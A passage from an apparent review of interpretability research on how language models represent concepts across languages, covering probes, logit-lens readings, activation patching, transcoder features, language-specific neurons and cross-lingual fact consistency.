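An and colleagues examined the network's internal workings using three tasks, each with 200 test questions per language and four answer options. In the first, the model combines relations such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A" to give the position of one object relative to another. In the second, it gives the direction it is facing after a series of turns. In the third, it gives the final coordinates after a series of movements through a grid.

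| Accuracy | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, relative position | 49.0% | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, direction faced | 28.0% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, final coordinates | 62.0% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, relative position | 4.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, direction faced | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, final coordinates | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

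Llama's scores don't measure its grasp of space in any of the three languages, because it did not follow the answer format. Guessing gives 25%, and the probability of guessing wrong on all 200 questions is about 1 in 10²⁵, so Llama must have been producing something other than the letter of an option, such as the first word of a sentence. Its internal activity supports this, since probes could read the relative position of the objects from Llama about as well as from Qwen.

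An and colleagues score each probe by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On the direction task, where Qwen performed close to chance, the best probe in each language scored about 0, so the task can't show whether languages share a representation of direction.

An and colleagues also report that removing the features they rated most important lowered accuracy on the direction task by 29%, which seems to contradict this. But accuracy started at only 26% to 28%, so it cannot have fallen by 29 percentage points. If it fell by 29% of its original value, it dropped to about 20%, which is worse than guessing. That would suggest that removing the features interfered with choosing an option, not that the features represented a direction.

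Probes did find something in the other two tasks, relative position and coordinates. In Qwen, the best probe for relative position scored 0.37 in English, 0.24 in Chinese and 0.26 in Arabic, and the best probe for coordinates scored 0.40, 0.46 and 0.42. The best layers were always 19 or 20 in Qwen and between 22 and 26 in Llama. This suggests that the model works out positions at the same stage in each language.

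For relative position, however, there could be a much simpler explanation, which is that the probe reads off a tally of direction words. A description that contains "right of" more often than "left of" will tend to place the final object to the right. An and colleagues publish their recipe for generating the questions, so we can calculate how well a tally would do. A description contains 6.5 relations on average, and about 2.76 of them lie on the path between the two objects in the question. Because the relations are chosen independently, a tally of all of them would score an R² of about 2.76/6.5, or 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the best probe in English.

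The probe results for relative position don't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a learned world model, because a simple tally of the input does just as well. The direction task meets the condition, because the effect of a turn depends on the direction faced before it, but the probes found nothing there. The coordinate task partly meets it, since it mixes simple movements with rotations and reflections. The evidence is strongest for this task, because changing the activity in the middle layers also changed the answers.

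Qwen was much less accurate in Arabic than in Chinese on relative position, but the probes did equally well in both. This could mean that the model has the spatial information in Arabic but fails to use it, as Lu and colleagues found with facts. But if the probes were picking up little more than word counts, the model may never have worked out the position in either language.

An and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features across languages. Ranking the features by how often they were active showed some overlap between languages, but ranking them by their estimated effect on the answer showed substantially less. From this, they conclude that the model reaches similar results in different languages by different internal pathways.

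The paper doesn't give a figure for this overlap, and its method makes the overlap hard to interpret. It appears to use a separate autoencoder for each language. Two autoencoders can divide the same activity into features in different ways, so a feature in the English one doesn't automatically correspond to one in the Arabic one, and the paper doesn't explain how they were matched. Each autoencoder also had about 115,000 features and at most 420,000 word fragments to learn from, fewer than four per feature, which makes two autoencoders more likely to differ by chance.

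The results lack a comparison between two autoencoders trained on different samples of English. If their most influential features overlapped no more than those of English and Arabic, the low overlap would not be evidence of a difference between the languages. A single autoencoder trained on all three languages would avoid the problem of matching features between autoencoders.

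## Testing whether languages share concepts inside the model

An and colleagues' work on spatial features did not settle whether English, Chinese and Arabic share anything inside a model. Results are clearer for simpler content, such as the word "flower", the plural, or the opposite of "small". Researchers have decoded middle-layer activity into words, copied activity from one language to another, and traced individual features through the network.

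### Reading the middle layers as words

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to the Llama-2 models, which Meta trained mostly on English. In one task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower), and the model has to supply the Chinese word, 花. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer.

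The prompt contains no English, yet the middle layers gave "flower", and only the last layers gave 花. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translations into Chinese went through three stages on average.

| Layers | Likeliest reading | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | neither the English nor the Chinese word | about 14 bits |
| 41 to 70 | the English word | 1 to 2 bits |
| 71 to 80 | the Chinese word | still low |

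An uncertainty of n bits is like choosing among 2ⁿ equally likely word fragments. The reading therefore narrows from about 16,000 candidates to between two and four.

The logit lens scores each word by the dot product u · h, where h is the layer's activity and u is the word's output vector. When a model translates French into Chinese, high scores for English words could mean that it translates through English, or that it uses a language-neutral concept that lies close to English words.

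Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vector for "flower" is 0.8 times a concept direction plus 0.6 times an English direction, and that the vector for 花 is 0.5 times the same concept direction plus 0.87 times a Chinese direction. If the middle layers contain only the concept direction, at strength 10, "flower" scores 8 and 花 scores 5. Probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, so "flower" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as 花, even though the activity has no English component. If later layers add the Chinese direction at strength 6, the score for 花 rises to 5 + 0.87 × 6, or about 10.2, which is higher than the 8 for "flower".

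Wendler and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that concepts lie nearer to English words because the model was trained on so much more English. They also found that most middle-layer activity points in directions that hardly affect the logit lens reading. On a scale where a typical output word scores 100%, the activity scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. Those directions could hold a language-neutral concept, but the logit lens can't show what is in them.

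The apparent pivot depends on the training data. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that when Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, processes English text, the logit lens decodes its middle layers as Chinese. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, no language clearly dominates the middle layers, and the closest outputs are mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But BLOOM's activity for an English sentence still resembled its activity for the Chinese translation more than for an unrelated Chinese sentence, especially in the middle layers. A model can therefore share representations between languages even when the logit lens detects no pivot.

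Wu and colleagues also found that when Llama-3 completes sums written in digits, its activity passes close to English number words. Completing "5+3" doesn't require translating it into English, so closeness to English words is weak evidence of translation.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) used the ordinary logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe to identify the language of the same activity. The tuned lens first learns to convert each layer's activity into the final layer's. The geometric probe finds the language whose typical activity is most similar, without using words. On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned far more probability to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question.

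Both alternatives can also bias the result. The tuned lens learns to predict the final, non-English output, so it may hide an intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The geometric probe learns from activity on text in each language, so it tends to pick up traces of the input language regardless of what else is there. Even so, its readings shifted temporarily towards English in the middle of one multilingual model, Aya-23. Nobody knows the right answer for any given layer, so the three methods can't be checked against it.

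Some models also use English in the steps they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied four AI agents that had a tool for translating tasks into English, and took that tool away. Removing the tool seemed to help, but once the comparison controlled for length, it lowered agreement between languages in the three models that relied heavily on English and not in the one that relied on it least. When models were told to reason in the language of the task, under 1% of their responses complied. English clearly affects what these agents do, but an agent could write a plan in English whatever form its middle layers use. To find out whether hidden activity matters, researchers have to change it.

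### Copying a concept between languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on pairs of translation prompts. For example, Llama 2 7B had to translate "book" from German into Italian in the first prompt and "lemon" from French into Chinese in the second. They copied the activity at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

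| Layer copied | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12 to 16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17 to 31 | libro ("book" in Italian) |

Copying a layer between 12 and 16 changes the language but not the concept, so the two must be at least partly separate. This result also suggests that the model determines the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual questions that found the opposite order, so the order may depend on the task.

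To change the concept while keeping the output language, they copied activity at the word being translated instead of at the end of the prompt. If activity for the German word for "book" replaces activity for the French word for "lemon", the model should answer with the Chinese word for "book". Success with a single German prompt would be weak evidence of a shared concept, because the model can also translate German into Chinese and so could succeed with a purely German representation.

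Dumas and colleagues averaged the activity for "book" over prompts in several languages. They reasoned that if each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a mixture that the model couldn't use. Instead, averaging improved the translations, and the pattern held in six other models, including Llama 2 70B. This is good but not conclusive evidence for a shared concept, since an average of separate German, Italian and Spanish patterns might keep enough of each for later layers to use.

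The method also works for sentiment, which is less concrete than a noun. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activity for "Good" and for "Bad" and added it to the model's activity while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. The English words shifted the text's sentiment about as effectively as the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency.

### How early the sharing appears

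*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated concept patching on 26 copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, saved at different points in training. Suppose the model is translating the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt) into French, and the researchers replace its activity for that word with the average activity for "mill" from prompts in other languages. If the model answers "moulin", French for "mill", it has used a concept that came from neither Estonian nor French.

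The researchers tested 256 pairs of nouns and required the whole word to be right, because a correct first fragment could turn into the wrong word, as when "organ" becomes "organizer". For most pairs of languages, EuroLLM produced the planted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same concept normally, from early in training. If the model had begun with separate concepts for each language and merged them later, patching should have failed on the early copies. But the 26 copies span four trillion word fragments of training, or one for about every 150 billion on average, so the test would have missed a short period of separate concepts before the first copy.

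Körner and colleagues also took activity from prompts that copy an English word. When the model had to answer in English, this activity worked best at first. When the model had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the averages from other languages, which included no English, did as well or better. That is hard to explain if concepts are stored in English. The averages' success may partly be because they covered dozens of language pairs, which removed more noise, while the English activity covered only one.

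The concepts were more available in some languages than in others. Patching helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. Results were unstable for translations from Swahili, which was not in the training data. The model got common words right early in training but almost never got some rare ones right.

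Native speakers checked the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado", which counted as wrong, and with patching it answered "attorney". The other languages in the average have different words for the two, so averaging removed the ambiguity. This exaggerates how much patching improves translation, but it fits the idea that the average carries a meaning rather than a French word.

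Later in training, the model seems to learn how to express the concepts in each language. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, its developers switched from texts aligned mainly with English to texts aligned across many languages, and translation of the lower-resource languages improved. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar pattern in Apertus, where the last quarter of the layers accounted for most of the changes during training.

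### Whether English comes before the content

If a model translated a French sentence into English internally, the content should be present by the time English appears. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested whether this order holds. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the model's internal activity at the end of the successful prompt into the failing prompt. As a control, they also copied activity from a different sentence. If the control works equally well, the copied activity carries no content.

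In Gemma-3-4B, copying the activity at layer 16 switched the output to English, regardless of which sentence it came from. The sentence's content began to matter at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same output language, copying layer 17 from the right sentence raised the translation score by 1.79 points on a 100-point scale, and copying it from the wrong sentence lowered the score by 2.35. In two other models, copying also affected the output language at an earlier layer than the content.

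| Model | Layers | Output switches to English | Content transfers | Closely related output languages separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The layers in the last column are the least certain. In Gemma, for example, copying turned Norwegian Nynorsk into Swedish in at most 12% of cases.

The order is evidence against translation into English, because the English signal at layer 16 appears before there is any content to translate. But this evidence covers only the last position in the prompt, and the model could have translated the sentence at an earlier one.

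Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default to English, but English was the requested language in all the successful prompts in these comparisons, so the copied activity may have carried that request instead. In the experiment with "book" and "lemon", a request for Italian also took effect before the concept did, which suggests that this early stage isn't specific to English.

The same order appeared when the models answered multiple-choice questions about a text. With activity from the right question, Gemma's accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while with activity from another question it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems, because the answers are the letters A to D in every language.

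### Tracing features through the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but also replaces part of the network's computation. This lets researchers estimate how strongly each feature affects later ones.

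In all three languages, features for "small" and for "opposite" led to features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each part separately.

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | "synonym", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "small" | "hot", from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
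| the language of the prompt | another language | "large" in the new language |

Features taken from English therefore worked in French and Chinese. The "synonym" features needed six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that the model can use the same features in all three languages, but not that it normally uses them to the same degree in each.

English still had an advantage. The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to the French or Chinese words. The French and Chinese words depended more on features specific to the output language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

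The measured overlap between languages depends on what counts as a shared feature. The main steps that Lindsey and colleagues labelled as multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active in all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified trace for every language. Neither percentage applies to the whole network, because the 27 features were chosen for their part in the shared steps.

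For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many subjects and computed the Jaccard index for each pair of languages, which is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The improvement was greatest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs with different scripts. Anthropic reports in a summary of this work that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The two models needed separate transcoders, so differences between the transcoders could account for part of the gap.

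The overlap also rises as text samples get longer, as Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found in *Circuits Updates*. To check whether longer samples merely collect more accidental matches, they compared single sentences from the same paragraph in English and French. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less. The model therefore seems to build a fuller shared representation as it reads. If so, experiments on single words may underestimate how much languages share.

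Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested grammatical concepts in more languages, 23 in total, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained one sparse autoencoder for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and used it for all the languages, so they did not have to match features between autoencoders. For each language they trained probes to detect properties such as number, gender and tense, then found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For the same property, two languages shared at most about 21 of their 32 features, an overlap of 50%. The results were broadly similar in both models, although Llama-3 was trained mainly on English and Aya-23 was built for many languages.

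Removing the features that two or more languages shared lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounts for most of the drop. Both figures measure the probes' accuracy, not the model's own answers, but Brinkmann and colleagues also used such features to change grammatical properties in the model's translations.

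One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. This comes close to the test with a distinction that English lacks, since English marks gender only in pronouns such as "he" and "she". However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on mostly English text, so the autoencoders may have few features for patterns found only in, say, Turkish, which would make the languages look more alike than they are.

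Training data might still explain the sharing, if models learn a common set of concepts only because English dominates. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests this by training small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data, and another on four languages without any English. The paper scores each feature by how evenly it is active across the five languages,

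H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅)/ln 5,

where each p is one language's share of the texts in which the feature is active. A feature found in one language only scores 0, one split equally between two scores 0.43, and one split equally between all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the proportion of English. The model without English showed the same pattern, with the most sharing in layers 5 and 6. Sharing therefore doesn't require English, or even a dominant language. It may require enough layers, since models with only four layers didn't show this pattern. Some content stayed separate even in the larger models, and words such as "the" relied largely on language-specific features.

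Autoencoder features miss some of the activity that strongly affects a model's output. When Qian and Scherrer copied whole patterns of activity, 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs switched to English. When they used autoencoder features for English instead, only 0% to 5% did, no more than without any intervention. The autoencoder's error also varies between models. It was 4% to 10% of the size of the original activity in Gemma, but 45% to 74% in Llama-3.1-8B.

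### What remains of the four possibilities

Fully separate world models can't explain these results, at least for common nouns, basic grammar and simple adjectives. The decisive evidence is that activity averaged over some languages produces the right word in another, and that a feature taken from an English prompt has the same effect in Chinese. The logit lens alone would not have ruled out separate models.

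Translation scores point the same way. If a model had separate machinery for each pair of languages, some pairs should do much better than the model's general ability in each language would predict. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, found little sign of this. They fitted

score = average + source-language effect + target-language effect,

with nothing specific to the pair, and this explained 93% of the variation in translation scores for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B. But a model that translated everything through English would fit the formula too, because its score would depend on how well it gets from the source language into English and from English into the target language.

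Multilingual models in general are unlikely to work by translating literally into English. Models trained without any English still share features across languages, and the gender feature preserves a distinction that English mostly lacks. A weaker version of the English pivot remains plausible for models trained mostly on English. In this version, concepts would be shared across languages but lie closer to English words and produce them more easily. This would explain the English readings in Llama-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's default to English, but it doesn't fit every model, since BLOOM has no clear pivot.

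The evidence best fits the view that the amount of sharing between languages varies, though this is also the easiest of the four views to satisfy. Sharing is greatest in the middle layers and for common concepts, and it probably increases with model size. A single model of the world with translation only at the input and output is also too simple. Languages share less for rare words and grammatical words than for common nouns, and Kim and colleagues found that the model uses partly different attention heads to answer the same question in different languages.

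It is uncertain how far that increase continues, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and the 2026 experiments on internal activity used open models with at most about nine billion parameters.

Sharing a concept can also cause errors. If the model learned its representation of "in front of" mainly from English, and the equivalent Hausa phrase activates the same representation, the model will tend to apply the English convention in Hausa. GPT-4o's answers in COMFORT fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by patching spatial words between the two languages.

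## Testing what stays specific to one language

Copying a concept from one language to another can show that a model uses it in both, but not whether learning one language changes how the model represents concepts in another. It also can't show which parts of the network and which facts remain tied to a single language.

### Training the same model with and without a second language

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compares how English-only and bilingual models represent English concepts. The researchers trained 40 small models with the same architecture and training recipe, each with 310 million parameters. They trained some only on English and the others on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

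This is close to a direct test of linguistic relativity. Tzeltal and Dutch speakers differ in landscape and schooling as well as language, and nobody can raise the same child twice, once with Persian and once without. These models differ only in their training text and how long they were trained. But the experiment doesn't fully separate a language from what people write in it. The Persian text is not a translation of the English text, so a model could pick up new associations from the subjects of Persian subtitles and children's books rather than from the language itself. Training another model on English translations of the Persian text would help distinguish the two.

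Separately trained networks store information in different coordinates. For each pair of models, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore rotated one model's representations until 3,000 common English words lined up with the other's as closely as possible. A rotation leaves the distances within a model unchanged. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each falls along 50 contrasts, such as white to red or individualism to collectivism. For one contrast, the disagreement between two models is

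D = average of |x · u − x′ · u′|,

where x and x′ are the two models' representations of a concept after the rotation, and u and u′ are the directions from one end of the contrast to the other. Two English-only models that start from different random numbers also disagree, so the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between such models. The table gives the median across the eight languages.

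| What the two models have in common | English documents | Disagreement between English-only models | Extra with a second language | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | different | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | different | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The extra disagreement was above zero in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four set-ups), but it was small. Retraining with a different random seed shifted English concepts 6 to 14 times as much as the extra shift from the second language.

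The 32 results are also not fully independent, because the comparisons for different languages share English-only models and each bilingual condition was run only once. The figures for English-only models come from only three pairs, whose disagreement had a standard deviation of 0.18 after the shorter training and 0.30 after the longer. The two smallest effects are therefore at most about one standard deviation.

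Despite the controls, extra training or less English data could explain the results. When the models were trained on the same amount of English, the bilingual one trained for twice as long. When total training was equal, it was trained on half as much English. Disagreement between English-only models rose from 2.26 to 3.20 when training doubled, so training length clearly affects the measure. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how much of the effect comes from training length.

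Extra disagreement averaged slightly higher for ordinary physical words, such as those for body parts (0.48), than for the main concepts (0.39), which cover subjects such as religion, food and kinship. The effect therefore isn't specifically cultural, whatever its cause.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report a much larger effect in the layers that process context (0.386) than in the representations of words at the input (0.014). But English-only models disagree about twenty times as much in those layers as at the input, so the effect is a similar share of that disagreement in both places, about 14% in the layers and 11% at the input.

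Some concepts moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. With one run per language and so much random variation, any single example could be due to chance. Overall, the second language probably changes the models' English concepts slightly, as the weak form of linguistic relativity predicts. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether this affects what the models write.

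### Finding neurons that serve one language

A neuron is a single unit in the parts of the network that process each position in the text separately. To find neurons specific to one language, researchers usually run text in several languages through the model and record how often each neuron is active (has a value above zero) in each language. They then compute the entropy of these rates, the same measure of evenness used to show how widely small models' features were shared between languages. A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0.

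*Language Arithmetics* (2025) applied this measure to models of 8 to 32 billion parameters in 21 languages. Related languages shared some language-specific neurons, and languages in non-Latin scripts had more specialised ones. Language-specific neurons were concentrated in the later layers, which fits the evidence that models turn shared concepts into the words of a particular language near the end of processing.

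The measure misses neurons that respond to a language by going further below zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares all the values that a neuron takes in each language. The overlap between two languages is

overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv,

where p and q are the distributions of the neuron's value v in the two languages. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method selects neurons for which one language, or a small group, overlaps little with all the others.

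In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 2,972 single-language neurons for seven languages, well under 1% of the total. Most of the English ones had a negative average value on English text, so the entropy measure could not have detected them. Chinese had almost no single-language neurons. Of the neurons associated with Chinese, 93% were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese, which shares many of its characters.

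The researchers disabled a language's neurons by replacing their values with the average for the other languages, then tested the model's reading comprehension and school mathematics.

| Test of Llama-3.1-8B | Drop in the language whose neurons were disabled | Average drop in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 4.9 points | none |
| Mathematics | 9.4 points | 0.2 points |

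The model started at 47% on the reading test, where guessing gives 25%, so it lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. As a control, the researchers shifted the same number of randomly chosen neurons by a comparable amount, which had about 1% of the effect on how well the model predicted text. By contrast, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core of parameters shared by several languages disrupted all of those languages.

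A neuron can be very active in one language without being necessary for it. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore select neurons by the effect of intervening on them. In English, Chinese and Vietnamese, masking the neurons selected for one language mainly reduced performance in that language, but it also had some effect on the others.

### Whether these neurons hold knowledge

Some of these neurons help control the output language. In the overlap-method study, setting English neurons to their usual values for English text and overriding the original language's neurons switched the output to English in over 95% of cases. Switching away from English depended on different neurons. Overriding 68 English neurons whose average values were negative switched the output 76% of the time, while overriding 68 whose averages were positive did so 15% of the time. Control is spread over many neurons,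 and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found none that sets the output language by itself.

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), researchers disabled 1,000 neurons that help move Llama-3-8B's activity towards the output language. The model often produced gibberish, but sometimes it answered the question coherently in another language, such as English. This suggests that the neurons are used to express an answer rather than store it. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds that neurons tied to a culture are largely separate from those tied to its language.

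In the reading test, the passage contains the answer and the model only has to choose among four options. The drop in scores therefore suggests that some language-specific neurons help the model understand the language as well as control its output.

These experiments don't rule out that some language-specific neurons store facts. Scores in other languages held up, but understanding a given passage and doing school mathematics don't require facts the model learned from only one language. A better test would be to disable a model's Japanese neurons and ask it, in English, about something it had learned only from Japanese text. If it could no longer answer, those neurons either held the fact or were needed to retrieve it.

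### Facts learned in one language and asked in another

*ECLeKTic* (2025) already provides suitable questions for that test, drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. It assumes that models have read those articles, probably several times, and have seen little about their subjects in the other eleven languages. Piratla and colleagues tested five models on its questions.

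| Model | Right in the article's language | Right in another language | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 29.0% |

GPT-5 was only six points less accurate in the other languages, but its answers changed more often than that gap suggests. It was right in the article's language and wrong in the other one 13.7% of the time (64.6 − 50.9), and the reverse was true 7.7% of the time (58.6 − 50.9). The second figure should be close to zero if a model can only lose facts when asked in a language other than the one it learned them in. Much of it is probably variation between runs, and if so, some of the 13.7% is too. This agrees with Piratla and colleagues' earlier finding that answers in a second language are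 mostly more scattered, rather than centred on a different fact.

Names cause much of the difficulty. When Piratla and colleagues translated questions but kept the names as written in the article's language, the drop in accuracy shrank by 60% to 70% in Gemini 2.0 models. A model may have stored facts about a person but fail to connect them to the person's name when it is written in Hebrew letters.

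A model can also be unreliable on facts that appear in many languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) wrote four-option questions about nearly 59,000 facts in twelve languages. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 54.2% of the time in the nine languages with the most text and 42.3% in the other three, but it answered only 5.3% of the facts correctly in all twelve. Getting a fact right in every language becomes harder with each language added. If the model's answers in each language were independent, it would get only about 0.03% of the facts right in all twelve, so its answers are strongly related across languages.

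Increasing a model's size reduces the differences between languages but doesn't eliminate them. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still answered everyday trivia unevenly across languages. Small models built for French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English.

### Missing, out of reach or lost at the output

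A wrong answer in one language can have at least three causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong in every language, however often it is asked | Training on the fact |
| The fact is stored, but the question doesn't retrieve it | Right in another language, or after the model switches language | Letting the model reason in another language |
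| The model reaches the right answer but doesn't express it | The right answer leads in the middle layers and then disappears | Correcting the last step |

Before choosing between them, a researcher should check that the model understands the question. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) reports results from short comprehension tasks given to people and three models. In Japanese, people were right 98% of the time and GPT-4o 59%. GPT-4o scored 82% in English and 94% in Spanish, so English is not always the best language to compare with.

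*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models store facts they fail to retrieve. The study used ECLeKTic questions and changed only the instructions, so the model's parameters stayed the same.

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4% |
| Reason in the language of the question | 44.6% |
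| Translate into English and answer there | 47.6% |
| Use the language of the original article | 51.0% |
| Work out which language is likely to cover the subject, and use that | 53.1% |

Reasoning improved results by about six points, and letting the model choose the language added another eight or nine. Using English worked better than staying with the language of the question, but it was not the best option. If a network stored every fact in a form it could reach as easily from English as from any other language, choosing Spanish would not help.

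In one example, the model had to say in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. It answered the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess, when it worked in English, but correctly answered the National University of La Plata when it worked in Spanish.

A gain can also come from spelling a name correctly rather than retrieving a fact. Another example asks in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district, and the right answer is Preconsa. In English, the model garbled the name as "Prikon" and found nothing. In Spanish, it spelled the name correctly, which practically gave it the answer.

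In the third case, the failure comes at the output, as in about a fifth of the errors that Lu and colleagues found in a small Llama model. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model a claim in one of several languages and always having it answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE. The model never has to produce the answer in another language, so any remaining difference in accuracy between languages must have another cause. The paper also trains a probe at several layers to check whether the information needed to judge the claim is present before the model answers.

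### Agreement corrected for accuracy

The simplest measure of consistency is how often a model gives the same answer in two languages, but this depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time in both English and Spanish must give the same answer to at least 90% of questions, even if it never gets the same question wrong in both languages.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, correct for this with a measure called κₚ. For a model that gives one definite answer to each multiple-choice question, it is

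κₚ = (o − e)/(1 − e), with e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(C − 1).

Here o is the share of questions with the same answer in both languages, a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, C is the number of options, and e is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. The first term of e covers questions where both answers are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong but match by chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

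The figures in this example are invented, with four options per question.

| Languages | Accuracy | Same answer | Expected | κₚ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 90% and 90% | 85% | 81.3% | 0.20 |
| Swahili and Yoruba | 50% and 50% | 60% | 33.3% | 0.40 |
| English and Swahili | 90% and 50% | 55% | 46.7% | 0.16 |

English and Spanish have the highest raw agreement, but nearly all of it comes from the model's high accuracy in both languages. In Swahili and Yoruba, the model tends to get the same facts right and make the same mistakes, so agreement corrected for accuracy is twice as high as for English and Spanish.

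The correction doesn't make pairs with unequal accuracy fully comparable. In English and Swahili, the model can give the same right answer to at most 50% of the questions and the same wrong answer to at most 10%. Agreement therefore can't exceed 60%, and κₚ can't exceed 0.25. A score of 0.16 is well over half of that maximum, though it would be poor if the maximum were 1. *Fair Fact-Checking* uses a more direct measure, like that of Ifergan and colleagues: the share of correct English answers that are also correct in the other language. Its maximum here would be 56% (50/90).

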